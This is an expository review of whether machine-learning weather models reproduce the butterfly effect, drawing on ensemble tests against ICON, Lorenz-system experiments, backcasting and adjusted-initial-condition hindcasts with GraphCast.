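Testing for a limit took a separate set of ensembles, with ten sizes of initial difference from 100% down to 0.1%, each run for 45 days. Selz and Craig counted a forecast as useful until its DKE reached a quarter of the saturation level. They then calculated

$$1-\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

where $m_0$ is the time gained per tenfold cut in the initial error between 100% and 10%, and $m_1$ is the time gained per tenfold cut between 1% and 0.1%. Suppose the cut to 10% adds four days. If the cut from 1% to 0.1% also adds four days, the index is 0 and there is no sign of a limit. If it adds only 0.4 days, the index is 0.9.

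### What ICON and the networks did

On the 2.5 km grid, ICON's DKE grew by about five orders of magnitude in 12 hours, doubling about every 43 minutes on average. The wind differences themselves grew about 300-fold, to roughly a third of their initial size in an ordinary ensemble, so most of the benefit of a thousandfold better initial condition was gone. Growth then slowed, and after two days the DKE was doubling about once a day.

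The table compares ICON with the machine-learning models, which fell into two groups. FourCastNet and NeuralGCM appear in both groups because their behaviour depended on whether they ran on a CPU (an ordinary central processor) or a GPU (a graphics processor, which these networks normally run on).

| Sign | ICON | Pangu, Aurora; FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on a CPU | GraphCast, GenCast; FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on a GPU |
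|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in the first 12 hours | Very fast | Slow, or a slight fall | Raised, by widely varying amounts |
| Place of the differences | Areas of rain | Same areas as in an ordinary ensemble | Scattered evenly |
| Correlation with an ordinary ensemble's map | About 0.2 | Above 0.5 | Highly variable |
| Main scale after 12 hours | Smallest the model resolves | Larger than at the start | Somewhat smaller than at the start |
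| Share of growth from divergent wind | Above 50% | 30–40% | Below 50%, variable |
| Limit of predictability | 12–13 days | None | 15–17 days in GraphCast and NeuralGCM, doubtful in the others |

ICON showed all six signs on every grid that Selz and Craig tested for them (the 2.5 km grid needed too much computing for the 45-day runs). Early growth was somewhat slower on the coarser grids, but even the 80 km version behaved much more like the 2.5 km version than like any network. Smoothness therefore doesn't explain the networks' results. The limit of 12 to 13 days depends on the threshold of a quarter of saturation, which Selz and Craig call arbitrary, so it can't be compared directly with limits based on full saturation, such as Judt's.

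Like Lorenz's 1963 equations, Pangu and Aurora have sensitive dependence without the butterfly effect. Small errors in them grow exponentially, at a rate that hardly depends on the size of the error. A forecasting centre that used either model to decide how much to spend on better observations would conclude that every tenfold improvement adds the same number of days of useful forecast, however many improvements came before it. In ICON, nearly all of the gain comes from the first tenfold improvement.

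The networks' design made little difference. Aurora, which had trained on a huge mixture of forecasts, analyses and climate simulations, did not show the effect, and neither did GenCast, which keeps realistic detail down to about 300 km. NeuralGCM, the hybrid, is the most informative case because it uses a network only for unresolved processes. Its grid spacing is close to 80 km, at which ICON did show the effect, so the grid is probably not the cause. The fault is therefore most likely in the learned part. Selz and Craig suspect the training data, while Hassanzadeh and colleagues have a different account of what the data lack.

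The measure of divergent wind is the least reliable of the six. Calculating it properly requires the rate at which temperature changes with height. The networks' levels are too widely spaced to give this accurately, so Selz and Craig assumed the same rate everywhere. The other five measures don't rely on this assumption.

### Fast growth from rounding errors

In 2024, Selz and Craig reported that GraphCast and FourCastNet, like Pangu, lacked fast early growth. Of the networks in the 2026 tests, GraphCast came closest to ICON's early growth. If those tests had measured only the growth rate and the limit, GraphCast might have been mistaken for a model with a somewhat weak butterfly effect.

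On maps, the differences between GraphCast's forecasts were spread unrealistically evenly over wet and dry regions. At small scales, they also stopped growing too early. The difference between two unrelated wind fields has twice the energy that each field contains at a given scale, so real differences should grow to that level, but GraphCast's reached no more than a tenth of it.

When Selz and Craig moved FourCastNet and NeuralGCM from a GPU to a CPU, the fast growth disappeared. GraphCast's differences shrank to about a fifth of their size. Pangu gave the same result on both, and they couldn't run Aurora or GenCast on a CPU. The cause is probably numerical precision, because networks on a GPU often calculate with fewer digits to save time. Suppose the wind is 30 metres per second and two members differ by 0.001. If the processor rounds to one part in a thousand, the rounding error can be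 as large as 0.015, or 15 times the difference under test. The two members may round in opposite directions, which pushes them apart. Some GPU calculations also vary slightly from one run to the next with identical inputs.

Rounding noise can also produce a false limit of predictability. In the error-growth equation that Zhang and colleagues fitted to their twin experiments, any constant source of new error makes the limit finite, whether the error comes from clouds or from rounding in the hardware. GraphCast's two limits fit this explanation. Its noise was about five times weaker on the CPU, a difference of 2.3 doublings. DKE doubles about once a day, so the weaker noise should have extended the limit by a little over two days, and the limit did move from about 15 days to about 17.

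Hassanzadeh and colleagues checked for this problem in their tests of Pangu. They used higher precision throughout and confirmed that members with identical starting states stayed identical. When they lowered the precision, the members diverged noticeably faster.

### Networks that make their own ensembles

Of the six models that Selz and Craig tested as single forecasters, four were already designed to produce ensembles or now have relatives that are. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) compared four of these probabilistic models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble: GenCast, AIFS ENS, FourCastNet 3 and the ensemble version of NeuralGCM. Each had 50 members and ran for five days, again from 26 June 2021. The differences between members were of ordinary size, and for the networks they came mainly from the random numbers each one uses.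 The comparison therefore tests how ordinary uncertainty develops at each scale, and tests the butterfly effect only indirectly.

At wavelengths of 4,000 km and more, the spread in three of the networks started too small, caught up with that of the physics-based ensemble in about 12 hours and then grew at the same rate. GenCast's spread was about right from its first step.

At a wavelength of 400 km, the NeuralGCM ensemble began with less than a tenth of the physics-based ensemble's DKE. It should have caught up quickly, but its DKE fell for a few hours and then levelled off. Chen and colleagues conclude that machine-learning models in general struggle with rapid early growth at small scales, but at this wavelength their evidence comes mostly from NeuralGCM. The other three models began with differences already near their maximum, so they could not show fast growth.

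Chen and colleagues also examined the wind's kinetic energy at each scale. GenCast, AIFS ENS and FourCastNet 3 had realistic amounts. NeuralGCM had too little at wavelengths below about 570 km, possibly because its training score excluded detail finer than about 500 km. Over four and a half days of forecast, the physics-based ensemble lost energy at small scales and gained it at the very largest. NeuralGCM changed similarly but less. FourCastNet 3 showed no clear loss at small scales, and GenCast and AIFS ENS gained energy there.

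They interpret this as a failure to pass energy from small scales up to large ones. The measurement doesn't quite establish that, because energy lost at 400 km could have moved to larger scales or to smaller ones, where friction removes it. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, which describes a similar test of GenCast, attributes the loss in physics-based models to dissipation. Either way, two of the networks gain small-scale energy when they should lose it. Chen and colleagues suspect that the random numbers the networks use are the cause. GenCast and AIFS ENS draw an independent number for each grid point, whereas the other two use random patterns that vary smoothly across the map.

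Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A spectral test of the butterfly effect and physical consistency*, found much the same fault in GenCast's forecasts from the whole of 2021, so it isn't limited to one day in June. At scales below about 400 km, the rotating and diverging parts of GenCast's wind were equally strong, as they would be in pure noise, whereas in the real atmosphere they differ. The fault was present from the first forecast step and also appeared in AIFS ENS and other versions of GenCast. A network's forecast can therefore have the right amount of energy at a given scale, and so look sharp and realistic, even though some of that energy isn't part of any weather system.

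### Other dates and shorter steps

Both of Selz and Craig's studies use the same single starting date, which is a weak basis for a general claim. The date was at least favourable for finding the butterfly effect, and the runs covered the whole globe, including the southern winter. Selz and colleagues had also found ICON's limit using 12 dates spread over a year. For the networks, Hassanzadeh and colleagues started 16-member ensembles once a month through 2020 and 2021. In the 24-hour Pangu network and a similar network they trained themselves, perturbations again grew slowly, whatever their size.

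They also ran each of Pangu's four networks on its own, which the earlier studies had not done. Small errors grew faster in the networks with shorter time steps. With the one-hour network, the growth was rapid, depended on the size of the initial error and came close to ICON's. The errors began growing at small scales and spread to larger ones, as in Lorenz's 1969 theory. Rounding noise can't be the explanation, because identical members stayed identical.

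So a network trained on ERA5 can produce something that looks like the butterfly effect, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't call it the real effect. The early differences didn't reliably coincide with rain, and at the smallest scales they grew larger than physics allows. Some of the growth at high latitudes came from the network becoming unstable. The one-hour network also forecasts poorly, with useful skill for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour network. Nobody would use it alone, and Pangu's designers intended it only to fill in the hours between longer steps. Selz and Craig's finding therefore holds for Pangu as people use it, but not for every network that could be trained on the same data.

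### Whether daily forecasts suffer

After about two days, the members of every ensemble in the 2026 study, from ICON and all the networks, were diverging at a similar rate. Another comparison, *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), finds that forecast errors in several networks double in about 33 to 37 hours, in line with physics-based models. The networks have evidently learned how errors grow as highs and lows develop, which is the growth that matters in an ordinary forecast.

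Selz and Craig see no sign that the missing butterfly effect harms daily forecasts. Current errors in the initial conditions are about ten times too large for error growth from the smallest scales to dominate. *AI meets its match* (Sidik, 2023) reported the same judgement about the first Pangu study. The rounding noise doesn't matter in practice either, because ordinary uncertainty is much larger.

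Errors from small scales may matter much more in some situations than they do on average. Selz and Craig mention heavy thunderstorms over North America and tropical cyclones that turn into mid-latitude storms, both of which can disrupt the jet stream and spoil forecasts far downstream. Their own starting date had strong American thunderstorms, but they measured how the members diverged from each other, not how accurate the forecasts were. A better test would compare the networks' errors with those of a physics-based model over many such episodes.

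Craig and Selz, in *Predictability constraints on medium-range weather prediction*, note that Pangu's errors grow more slowly than ICON's even when they start at the size of today's initial errors. Chen and colleagues cite tests in which three different ways of perturbing Pangu all produced ensembles with too little spread. A forecaster who relied on such an ensemble would be overconfident, though the low spread may have more to do with Pangu's smoothness than with the butterfly effect.

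### ICON as the yardstick

Nobody has observed a difference of 1 millimetre per second growing in the real atmosphere, because the errors in any analysis are about a thousand times larger. Selz and Craig compare the networks with ICON, whose 2.5 km version they regard as the most accurate representation of reality available. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that a network isn't wrong merely because it disagrees with a numerical model, since numerical models also have shortcomings. *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) uses GraphCast to investigate the limit, and Selz and Craig cite it as an alternative view.

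The objection doesn't undermine the finding about noise. The atmosphere's predictability can't depend on which chip a forecaster uses, so the fast growth of tiny perturbations in FourCastNet and NeuralGCM is an artefact whether or not ICON is right.

The objection is stronger for Pangu and Aurora, whose slow error growth is wrong only if the real atmosphere amplifies tiny errors as ICON does. ICON's convection parameterization might exaggerate small differences if it switches storms on and off too abruptly. But the 2.5 km version runs without the deep-convection parameterization, and its errors grew fastest of all. ICON would have to be wrong about the thunderstorms it simulates directly, which is possible, since 2.5 km is still coarse for a cloud. Selz and Craig conclude that the physics-based models are more reliable on this question because their results are physically consistent and agree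 across resolutions, while the networks disagree with one another.

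## Learning chaotic systems whose equations are known

Selz and Craig could judge the weather networks only against another model, not against the atmosphere. Researchers can avoid this problem by training networks on a chaotic system whose equations they know. They can use the equations to generate the training data and to calculate the right answers to questions that weather records can't settle, such as how fast a tiny error should grow or what would have followed from a slightly different start. These systems are much simpler than the atmosphere, so a result applies to the atmosphere only if it depends on something the two have in common.

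### A random network and Lorenz's 1963 equations

In reservoir computing, a method from the early 2000s, most of the network is random and never changes. Pathak, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Using Machine Learning to Replicate Chaotic Attractors and Calculate Lyapunov Exponents*, applied it to Lorenz's three equations. The "reservoir" is a few hundred randomly connected units whose values $r$ change at each step according to

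$$r(t+\Delta t)=\tanh\big[A\,r(t)+W_{in}\,u(t)\big]$$

Here $u$ holds Lorenz's three variables, $A$ and $W_{in}$ are fixed random matrices, and tanh keeps every value between −1 and 1. Training uses a single linear regression to fit only the final weights, which turn $r$ into a prediction of the next $u$. To make a forecast, the researcher feeds each prediction back to the network as its next input.

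The network had 300 units and was trained on 100 of Lorenz's time units, or roughly 140 circuits of the spirals. Its forecast stayed close to the true solution for about 7 time units and then diverged, as any forecast of a chaotic system eventually must. But it went on tracing the same two spirals, and its successive peaks in $Z$ fell on the tent-shaped curve that Lorenz had plotted. A system with three variables has three Lyapunov exponents, and because the trained network is itself a set of known equations, its exponents could be calculated too.

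| | Lorenz's equations | First reservoir | Second reservoir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest exponent | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Middle exponent | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.1 |
| Smallest exponent | −14.6 | −10.5 | −9.9 |

The first reservoir had recovered the rate of error growth from data alone. The second differed only in the strength of its random connections. It also gave good short forecasts, but soon afterwards it settled into a regular cycle with no chaos.

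Even the first reservoir got the negative exponent wrong. This exponent measures how fast states away from the spirals return to them, and the training data lie almost exactly on the spirals. Pathak and colleagues found a similar gap when they moved on to the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes chaotic waves along a line. The network matched all the positive exponents well but lacked the one associated with a change in the waves' average height. The equation keeps that average constant, and the training data came from a single run, so the network had no examples of a different average.

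A single reservoir needs too much computation for a large system, so Pathak, Hunt and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Free Prediction of Large Spatiotemporally Chaotic Systems from Data*, divided 512 grid points among 64 reservoirs. Each reservoir predicted eight points, using those eight and six neighbours on either side. The forecasts stayed accurate for about eight Lyapunov times (one Lyapunov time is the time a small error takes to grow by a factor of 2.7). They then ran the true equation from the reservoirs' slightly wrong first output, and that forecast stayed accurate only a little longer. The learned rule was therefore very nearly as good as the true equation, and most of the eventual failure came from chaos amplifying the initial error.

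### Accurate steps, wrong long-run behaviour

The second reservoir was not an isolated case. Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024), in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, trained networks on 10,000 points from Lorenz's equations. One network had an average error below 5% on 8,000 test points, yet in a long run it followed a path that the real system almost never takes.

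The problem is the slopes of the learned rule. The Jacobian is the table of these slopes. It lists how much each variable's next value changes when one present value changes slightly, so it determines how small differences grow or shrink. A fitted rule can have nearly correct values everywhere and still have slopes that are far off. For example, adding $0.01\sin(1000x)$ to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 10. When Park and colleagues trained the same kind of network to match the Jacobian as well as the values, its overall error in the three exponents fell from 9.7 to 0.01, and its long-run statistics came out nearly right.

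That remedy requires the true Jacobian, which can't be computed without the equations. Ko, Giraldo and Lee (2026), in *Watch your neighbors*, estimate the same information from data. They take a state, find others close to it in the record, follow where they all go next, and train the network to spread the group out in the same way. This greatly improved the slopes on three small chaotic systems, and the long-run statistics were about as good as those of the best existing methods. The method relies on Lorenz's analogues, so it needs close neighbours, and weather records contain none for the state of a whole hemisphere.

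General-purpose forecasting networks do worse. In *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics*, Hemmer and Durstewitz (2025) gave several of them 2,000 steps from each of 54 systems to continue. The best of them predicted the next ten steps as well as DynaMix, a tiny network that Hemmer and Durstewitz had trained on 34 other simulated systems, but over 10,000 steps the general-purpose networks did much worse. Many settled into a fixed state or a simple cycle, and some just repeated the stretch they had received, which can look convincing on a graph. *Panda* (2025) introduces a rival network and reports that it has lower forecast errors than DynaMix across about 9,300 unseen systems. Hemmer and Durstewitz find that DynaMix reproduces long-run statistics better, so which network is better seems to depend on the measure used.

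*A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that how a network is trained appears to matter more than its design. During training, DynaMix, for instance, predicts from its own earlier predictions, with corrections from the data at intervals.

Chaos often amplifies errors too slowly to cause the long-run failures. In *Staying on the Attractor* (2026), a network that emulated three-dimensional turbulence made an error of about 5% in one step and broke down within roughly one turnover of the eddies. In that time, chaos would have raised a 5% error to only about 14%. In the runs that blew up, the energy grew about sevenfold.

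Neural networks can reproduce the long-run behaviour of at least some systems. *Conditioning on PDE Parameters to Generalise Deep Learning Emulation* (2025) describes a network that emulates a randomly stirred flow with jets. It reproduced how often the jets form and merge, even for parameter values absent from its training data, though some discrepancies grew towards one end of the parameter range.

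Some developers no longer try to match individual paths. The training method in *Learning to Emulate Chaos* (2026) aims to preserve long-run statistics instead. This is sensible for climate, but days drawn at random from past Januaries would also have the right statistics for January, even though they don't show how the weather evolves. *Stable probabilistic emulation of partially observed dynamical systems* (2026) argues that an emulator must also respond correctly to disturbances, and that researchers rarely check this.

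### Eight slow variables and 256 fast ones

Hassanzadeh and colleagues did check it, in a system where they could control exactly what the networks saw. Lorenz's 1963 equations can't serve for this, because they have only one scale and therefore no butterfly effect. The two-scale Lorenz 96 system has both large and small scales. With the constants they chose, it is

$$\frac{dX_i}{dt}=20-X_i-\sum_{j=1}^{32}Y_{i,j}+(X_{i+1}-X_{i-2})\,X_{i-1}$$

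$$\frac{dY_{i,j}}{dt}=X_i-10\,Y_{i,j}-100\,(Y_{i,j+2}-Y_{i,j-1})\,Y_{i,j+1}$$

The eight slow variables $X_i$ stand for the large-scale weather at eight places around a ring. Each drives 32 fast variables $Y_{i,j}$, which stand for small eddies, and the sum of those eddies acts back on that slow variable. The products represent advection, and the constant 20 keeps the system moving. The terms $-X_i$ and $-10\,Y_{i,j}$ act as friction, which slows the eddies ten times as fast as the large scales. One unit of time corresponds to about five days of weather.

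The researchers trained 12 networks on nine million steps of this system, or about 600 years. Half of the networks forecast the future and half the past, and half received only the slow variables while the others received all the variables. Each used a time step of 36 minutes (the numerical solver's step), 3 hours or 6 hours. All 12 had the same hidden layers and trained on squared error, but the learning rate and batch size were tuned separately for each.

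The networks given only slow variables every six hours most resemble real weather networks, whose data also lack small eddies and have gaps of hours. Hassanzadeh and colleagues call this loss coarse-graining, which means removing small scales, fast changes or some of the variables. The table compares the two extremes with the equations.

| | Lorenz 96 equations | All variables, 36-minute steps | Slow variables only, 6-hour steps |
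|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the slow variables after 4.5 days | – | About 7 times larger | Small |
| Growth of small differences | Faster when they start smaller | Faster when they start smaller | Same rate at every size |
| Doubling time of a tiny error in the slow variables | 3.8 hours | 3.1 hours | 30 hours |
| Running backwards | Blows up | Blows up | Skilful |

With complete data, an ordinary network trained on squared error learned something like the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh and colleagues call it "butterfly-like" because the differences at first grew even faster than in the equations. When the data left out the eddies, the network still forecast well but didn't reproduce the effect. Shorter time steps didn't restore it, and even in a network given the slow variables every 36 minutes, differences took about 27 hours to double.

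They also trained a network on the 1963 equations, and it reproduced the growth of differences of every starting size. Networks evidently have no general difficulty with sensitive dependence. The coarse-grained networks had difficulty because they lacked information about the small scales.

### Why the less complete network forecasts better

The complete network does worse, despite having more information, because it also has to predict the eddies. Its errors there double every few hours and soon spread to the slow variables. The other network has learned only the eddies' average effect for a given state of the slow variables, much as a parameterization would, and an average effect doesn't amplify errors in the same way.

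Hassanzadeh and colleagues think this is a major reason why weather networks are so accurate. It may also explain why finer data may not help a network the way a finer grid helps a physics-based model. A finer grid makes the model less dependent on hand-written parameterizations, which are a leading source of its errors. But it also introduces more small, fast-growing errors, so the gains at large scales diminish.

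However, the sevenfold gap probably overstates the disadvantage of complete data. The complete network had to predict 264 variables instead of eight, with hidden layers of the same size. After a single 36-minute step, its error in the slow variables was already about seven times that of the network given only those variables at the same interval (0.038 against 0.0056). Some of the gap may therefore come from the harder learning task, and a larger network might close part of it.

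A model can in principle both forecast well and behave like the system. A perfect copy of the equations, started from the exact state and run with exact arithmetic, would have made no error in this test. A network given only the eight slow variables cannot achieve this, because the same eight values can occur with different eddies and lead to different futures. The two goals conflict when the learned rule or the starting state is slightly wrong, because a model that behaves like the system then amplifies the error as fast as the system would. In weather forecasting, both the rule and the starting state are always wrong to some extent.

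The official Pangu-Weather networks show the same trade-off. The one-hour network, which has butterfly-like error growth, keeps useful skill for only 2.0 days, against 9.3 for the 24-hour network, though both were trained on ERA5 at its full resolution. This is weaker evidence than the Lorenz 96 result, because a two-day forecast takes 48 steps with the one-hour network and only two with the 24-hour network. Each step adds some error, so the one-hour network might well lose skill sooner even if coarse-graining had no effect.

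### Forecasting the past

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a network to forecast backwards by reversing the training pairs, so that it received Tuesday's weather and had to produce Monday's. They call the results backcasts. With 40 years of ERA5 data on a grid of about 100 km and 24-hour steps, the backcasts kept useful skill to 6.5 days into the past. An otherwise identical forecasting network kept useful skill to 9.1 days ahead.

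Physics seems to forbid this, because friction and mixing destroy information. Diffusion, for example, shrinks a temperature ripple of wavenumber $k$ by the factor

$$e^{-\kappa k^2 t}$$

where $\kappa$ measures how easily heat spreads. Running time backwards turns the minus sign into a plus, so the ripple grows, and so does any error in it. Suppose a ripple fades by a factor of $e$ in an hour. A rounding error of $10^{-16}$, typical of high-precision arithmetic, would reach size 1 after 37 hours of backward calculation. For a ripple a tenth as long, it would take 22 minutes.

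Chaotic systems with friction have the same problem. Reversing Lorenz's 1963 equations changes the sign of every exponent, so the exponent of −14.6 becomes the fastest rate of growth, and errors grow 16 times faster than when the equations run forwards. The backward paths also leave the spirals. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran the Lorenz 96 equations backwards, the values passed ten billion in less than five days of model time.

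The networks avoid this problem by estimating which earlier state most probably led to the present one, instead of running anything backwards. Suppose temperature anomalies halve each day on average, while new weather adds random changes. If today is 4 °C warmer than normal, the best forecast for tomorrow is 2 °C above normal. Undoing the halving would give 8 °C above normal for yesterday, but days that warm are rare, and today's warmth more probably came from a fairly ordinary day plus a random change. The best estimate for yesterday is therefore also 2 °C above normal, and in a steady random process like this one the past is exactly as predictable as the future.

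Coarse-graining makes the weather record look more like such a process, since it removes the small scales where friction acts most strongly. Some irreversibility survives, which would explain why the backcasts are worse than the forecasts. The difference is largest in the tropics, where heating by rain is strong. Forecasts of the east–west wind about 10 km up last 1.9 times as long as backcasts there, compared with about 1.4 times further north and south. In early trials, long backcasts ended in unstable or unrealistic states.

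Backcasting is a good reason to be cautious about what forecast skill can show. No atmospheric process turns Tuesday's weather into Monday's, yet a fitted rule can match the record in that direction for almost a week. Hassanzadeh and colleagues compare this to learning a video, which plays as easily backwards as forwards, but they don't conclude that weather networks learn only this way. I think the comparison alone would be unfair, because someone who knew the physics perfectly could make the same statistical estimate of yesterday's weather.

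### Three explanations for the missing butterfly effect

Selz and Craig blame errors in the training data. The analyses that networks learn from are about as uncertain as the initial conditions of a real forecast, so their errors are roughly a thousand times larger than the perturbations in the butterfly tests. A network can hardly learn the effects of such small perturbations from these data.

The training score also helps explain this behaviour. A network trained on squared error does best by predicting the average outcome over all the true states that an analysis could represent. Two analyses that differ by a millimetre per second represent almost the same set of true states, so the network should give almost the same forecast for both, as Pangu and Aurora do.

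Hassanzadeh and colleagues have a strong reply. Their Lorenz 96 data contain no analysis errors, and the effect still disappeared. The same happened with PlaSim, a simplified climate model. PlaSim's equations amplified tiny differences rapidly, but networks trained on its output didn't. The networks received this output on the model's own horizontal grid, which has a spacing of about 300 km. They mainly lacked some of the variables and the short time steps, since PlaSim advances in 20-minute steps and the data were 6 or 24 hours apart.

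These results show that a network can fail to reproduce the effect even when its training data contain no analysis errors. But such errors could still be an obstacle. A network trained on a record of the atmosphere that included every eddy, but with today's uncertainty about where the eddies were, might still not learn how tiny differences grow. Selz and Craig expect even a reanalysis fine enough to represent thunderstorms to fall short for this reason.

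The Lorenz 96 results are evidence against a third explanation, that averaging by the loss function alone removes the butterfly effect. All 12 networks were trained on squared error, but those with complete or nearly complete data still had butterfly-like growth. GenCast also lacks the butterfly effect, although its training doesn't reward an average.

Still, averaging and coarse-graining are hard to separate, because coarse-graining creates the uncertainty that the loss function averages away. If the data are complete, each state has only one possible successor, so the average successor is the true one. If the data leave out the eddies, a single slow state has many possible successors, and a network trained to minimise squared error will predict their mean. A diffusion network such as GenCast can sample one successor instead, but it does so using random noise, and the butterfly tests give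 every ensemble member the same noise, which may be why these networks also fail the tests.

Coarse-graining is the best-supported of the three, since changing the data alone made the effect appear and disappear in Lorenz 96. The evidence is weaker for real weather networks. A better test would be to train networks on a long, very fine simulation, whose true state is known exactly, and gradually remove its small scales. Selz and Craig think a network might in theory learn the butterfly effect from such a simulation, but they doubt that running one long enough is feasible. The network would also learn to copy the simulation rather than the atmosphere.

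Whether the effect is worth restoring depends on the purpose. Many weather models leave out sound waves, which take a lot of computation and hardly affect the weather. Small eddies and clouds matter much more. Hassanzadeh and colleagues worry most about networks that emulate climate. They cite work in which simple data-driven models with missing variables failed to reproduce how a system responds to a change in its forcing.

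### Why networks need less data than lookalikes

Van den Dool's estimate of $10^{30}$ years assumed that a forecaster needs a past weather map that matches today's over a whole hemisphere. Neural networks can learn to forecast from about 40 years of data, and the difference probably has several causes.

A network can fit a smooth rule between its examples, so it needs fewer of them. On Lorenz's idealised tent curve, a forecaster who predicts the next peak from the nearest past peak needs about 1,000 evenly spaced examples to get within 0.001, because the curve doubles any mismatch. A forecaster who fits two straight lines to the curve needs only two points on each. The difference is much larger for systems with many variables.

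Networks can also work locally, where a few decades of data do contain usable matches. Selz and Craig say weather networks probably find local analogues and generalise from them. The 64 reservoirs of 2018 were designed to work locally. When Pathak and colleagues made the line of waves eight times longer and added reservoirs in proportion, the forecasts stayed accurate for about as long as before.

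A network can apply what it learns in one place to another. When the wave equation was the same at every point, Pathak and colleagues could train one reservoir and use 64 identical copies of it with no loss of accuracy. Each moment of data then contains 64 examples of the same rule instead of one. The copies failed once the equation varied slightly from point to point. The real atmosphere obeys the same laws everywhere but has mountains and coasts, so weather networks can presumably share some, but not all, of what they learn between regions.

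Hassanzadeh and colleagues add coarse-graining to the list of ways to shorten the record needed. An analogue has to match the current state closely because the two soon diverge. Coarse-graining the record removes the small scales that drive them apart fastest, so a rougher match is enough. Nobody yet has a theory for calculating how many fewer years of data these methods require.

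## Hindcasts beyond thirty days from adjusted initial conditions

Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim of the University of Washington start from a known outcome and search for the initial state that would have made the forecast by GraphCast, an ordinary forecasting network, right. Backcasting also works back from a known outcome, but it requires a network trained to run from today to yesterday. Starting from the states Vonich and Hakim find, GraphCast can follow the large-scale weather for about four weeks, roughly twice the usual limit. Voosen (2025) notes in *30-day forecast*, a news story about the work, that these are hindcasts of past weather. Vonich and Hakim took them as evidence that the atmosphere is predictable for more than 30 days, but have since become less sure.

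### Working back from a known outcome

The calculation that adjusts a network's numbers during training can also adjust its inputs. Vonich and Hakim leave GraphCast's adjustable numbers alone and change the starting weather $x$ instead:

$$x_{i+1}=x_i-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $L$ is the squared error of the forecast, averaged over all places, variables and times in a chosen window, and $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment. Suppose a model doubles any temperature difference during a forecast, and the forecast comes out 4 °C too warm. The squared error is 16, and it rises at a rate of 16 per degree added to the starting temperature. With $\eta=0.1$, the first adjustment lowers the starting temperature by 1.6 °C and leaves the forecast 0.8 °C too warm. The second lowers it by another 0.32 °C and leaves the forecast 0.16 °C too warm.

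Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, describe the full procedure:

1. Run GraphCast for two days from ERA5 weather. (It needs two starting states, six hours apart.)
2. Compare each six-hour step with ERA5 for the same time.
3. Trace the error back through all the steps to the two starting states.
4. Adjust both states slightly and repeat, up to 100 times.
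5. Lengthen the window by three days and continue from the adjusted states.

They lengthen the window gradually because fitting a long forecast all at once is much harder. Beyond about five days, the error depends on the starting state in such a complicated way that the search can easily get stuck. A search took about four hours on one graphics processor, whose memory limited the window to 32 days.

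Forecasting centres similarly adjust a starting state to fit later observations. With a physics-based model, though, the computation required rises steeply once the window exceeds about 12 hours, according to Voosen.

### From one heatwave to 732 hindcasts

The first test was the Pacific Northwest heatwave of June 2021, when Lytton in British Columbia reached 49.6 °C. Vonich and Hakim (2024), in *Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave from Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis*, adjusted the starting state of a ten-day GraphCast forecast and cut its error over the region by more than 90%. With longer windows, adjustments improved forecasts up to about 22.5 days ahead. The same starting state improved a ten-day forecast from Pangu-Weather by a similar amount, so they concluded that the adjustments had little to do with errors in GraphCast itself.

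Their main study, first released in April 2025 and revised in 2026, covers 732 starting times, midnight and noon UTC on every day of 2020. The adjustments cut the squared error at day ten by 86% on average, with a range of 77% to 91%. An 86% cut in squared error reduces the typical error to about 37% of its former size.

These 732 searches fitted only the first 14 days, because longer windows need finer adjustments than 32-bit numbers can represent. For 61 of the dates, Vonich and Hakim switched to 64-bit numbers and extended the window to 32 days. The anomaly correlation for the height of the 500-hectopascal surface stayed above 0.6 until day 27.5 and remained statistically significant until day 33. According to Hakim and colleagues, an adjusted forecast was about as good on day 20 as an ordinary one was on day 7.

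The adjusted forecasts kept a nearly realistic amount of variation in most variables, so blurring doesn't explain the improvement. However, humidity was too smooth, and the forecast weather became too active after 25 to 30 days. When Vonich and Hakim repeated the procedure for 12 dates with MERRA-2, a NASA reanalysis, as both the starting point and the target, the improvements were as large or slightly larger.

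The adjustments are about as big as the errors in a typical analysis. They vary from date to date by about 0.3 °C in temperature 1.5 km up, and by about 5 metres in the height of the 500-hectopascal surface. On average they strengthen the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Balloon measurements suggest that part of this circulation is too weak in ERA5, so the average adjustment may be a real correction. But adding only this average to every starting state reduced forecast error by 1–2%. Nearly all the improvement came from adjustments specific to each date, which are much harder to check.

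### The same starting states in other models

If the adjustments bring the starting state closer to the real atmosphere, they should help other models too. When Vonich and Hakim gave all 732 adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, the average reduction in squared error peaked at 21% on day 4, compared with 62% for GraphCast that day, and some of Pangu's forecasts got worse.

Part of the difference arises because Pangu uses only one of the two adjusted states, has no input for vertical wind, and has a finer grid that required interpolation. Even so, Vonich and Hakim concluded that the adjustments partly compensate for errors in GraphCast, which reverses their conclusion from the heatwave.

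Miyawaki, Fei and colleagues (2025) had already questioned the heatwave result in *On the robustness of AI model forecast skill and initial condition uncertainty*. They ran eight machine-learning models from the adjusted heatwave state and from the starting state of one member of a 250-member ECMWF ensemble that had forecast the heatwave 12 days ahead. Accuracy varied widely among the models. In 1,000-member ensembles from NeuralGCM, more than one starting state led to an accurate long forecast, so an accurate forecast doesn't show that its starting state was the true one. Miyawaki and colleagues suggest that the improvement may come from errors in the starting state and the model cancelling each other.

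### Shadowing

A model run can shadow a record of the weather, meaning that it starts nearby and stays close, even when nobody could have predicted the record. To see how, take a system that doubles a number at each step, keeps only the part after the decimal point, and then receives a small random push $\xi_n$:

$$x_{n+1}=2x_n+\xi_n \pmod 1$$

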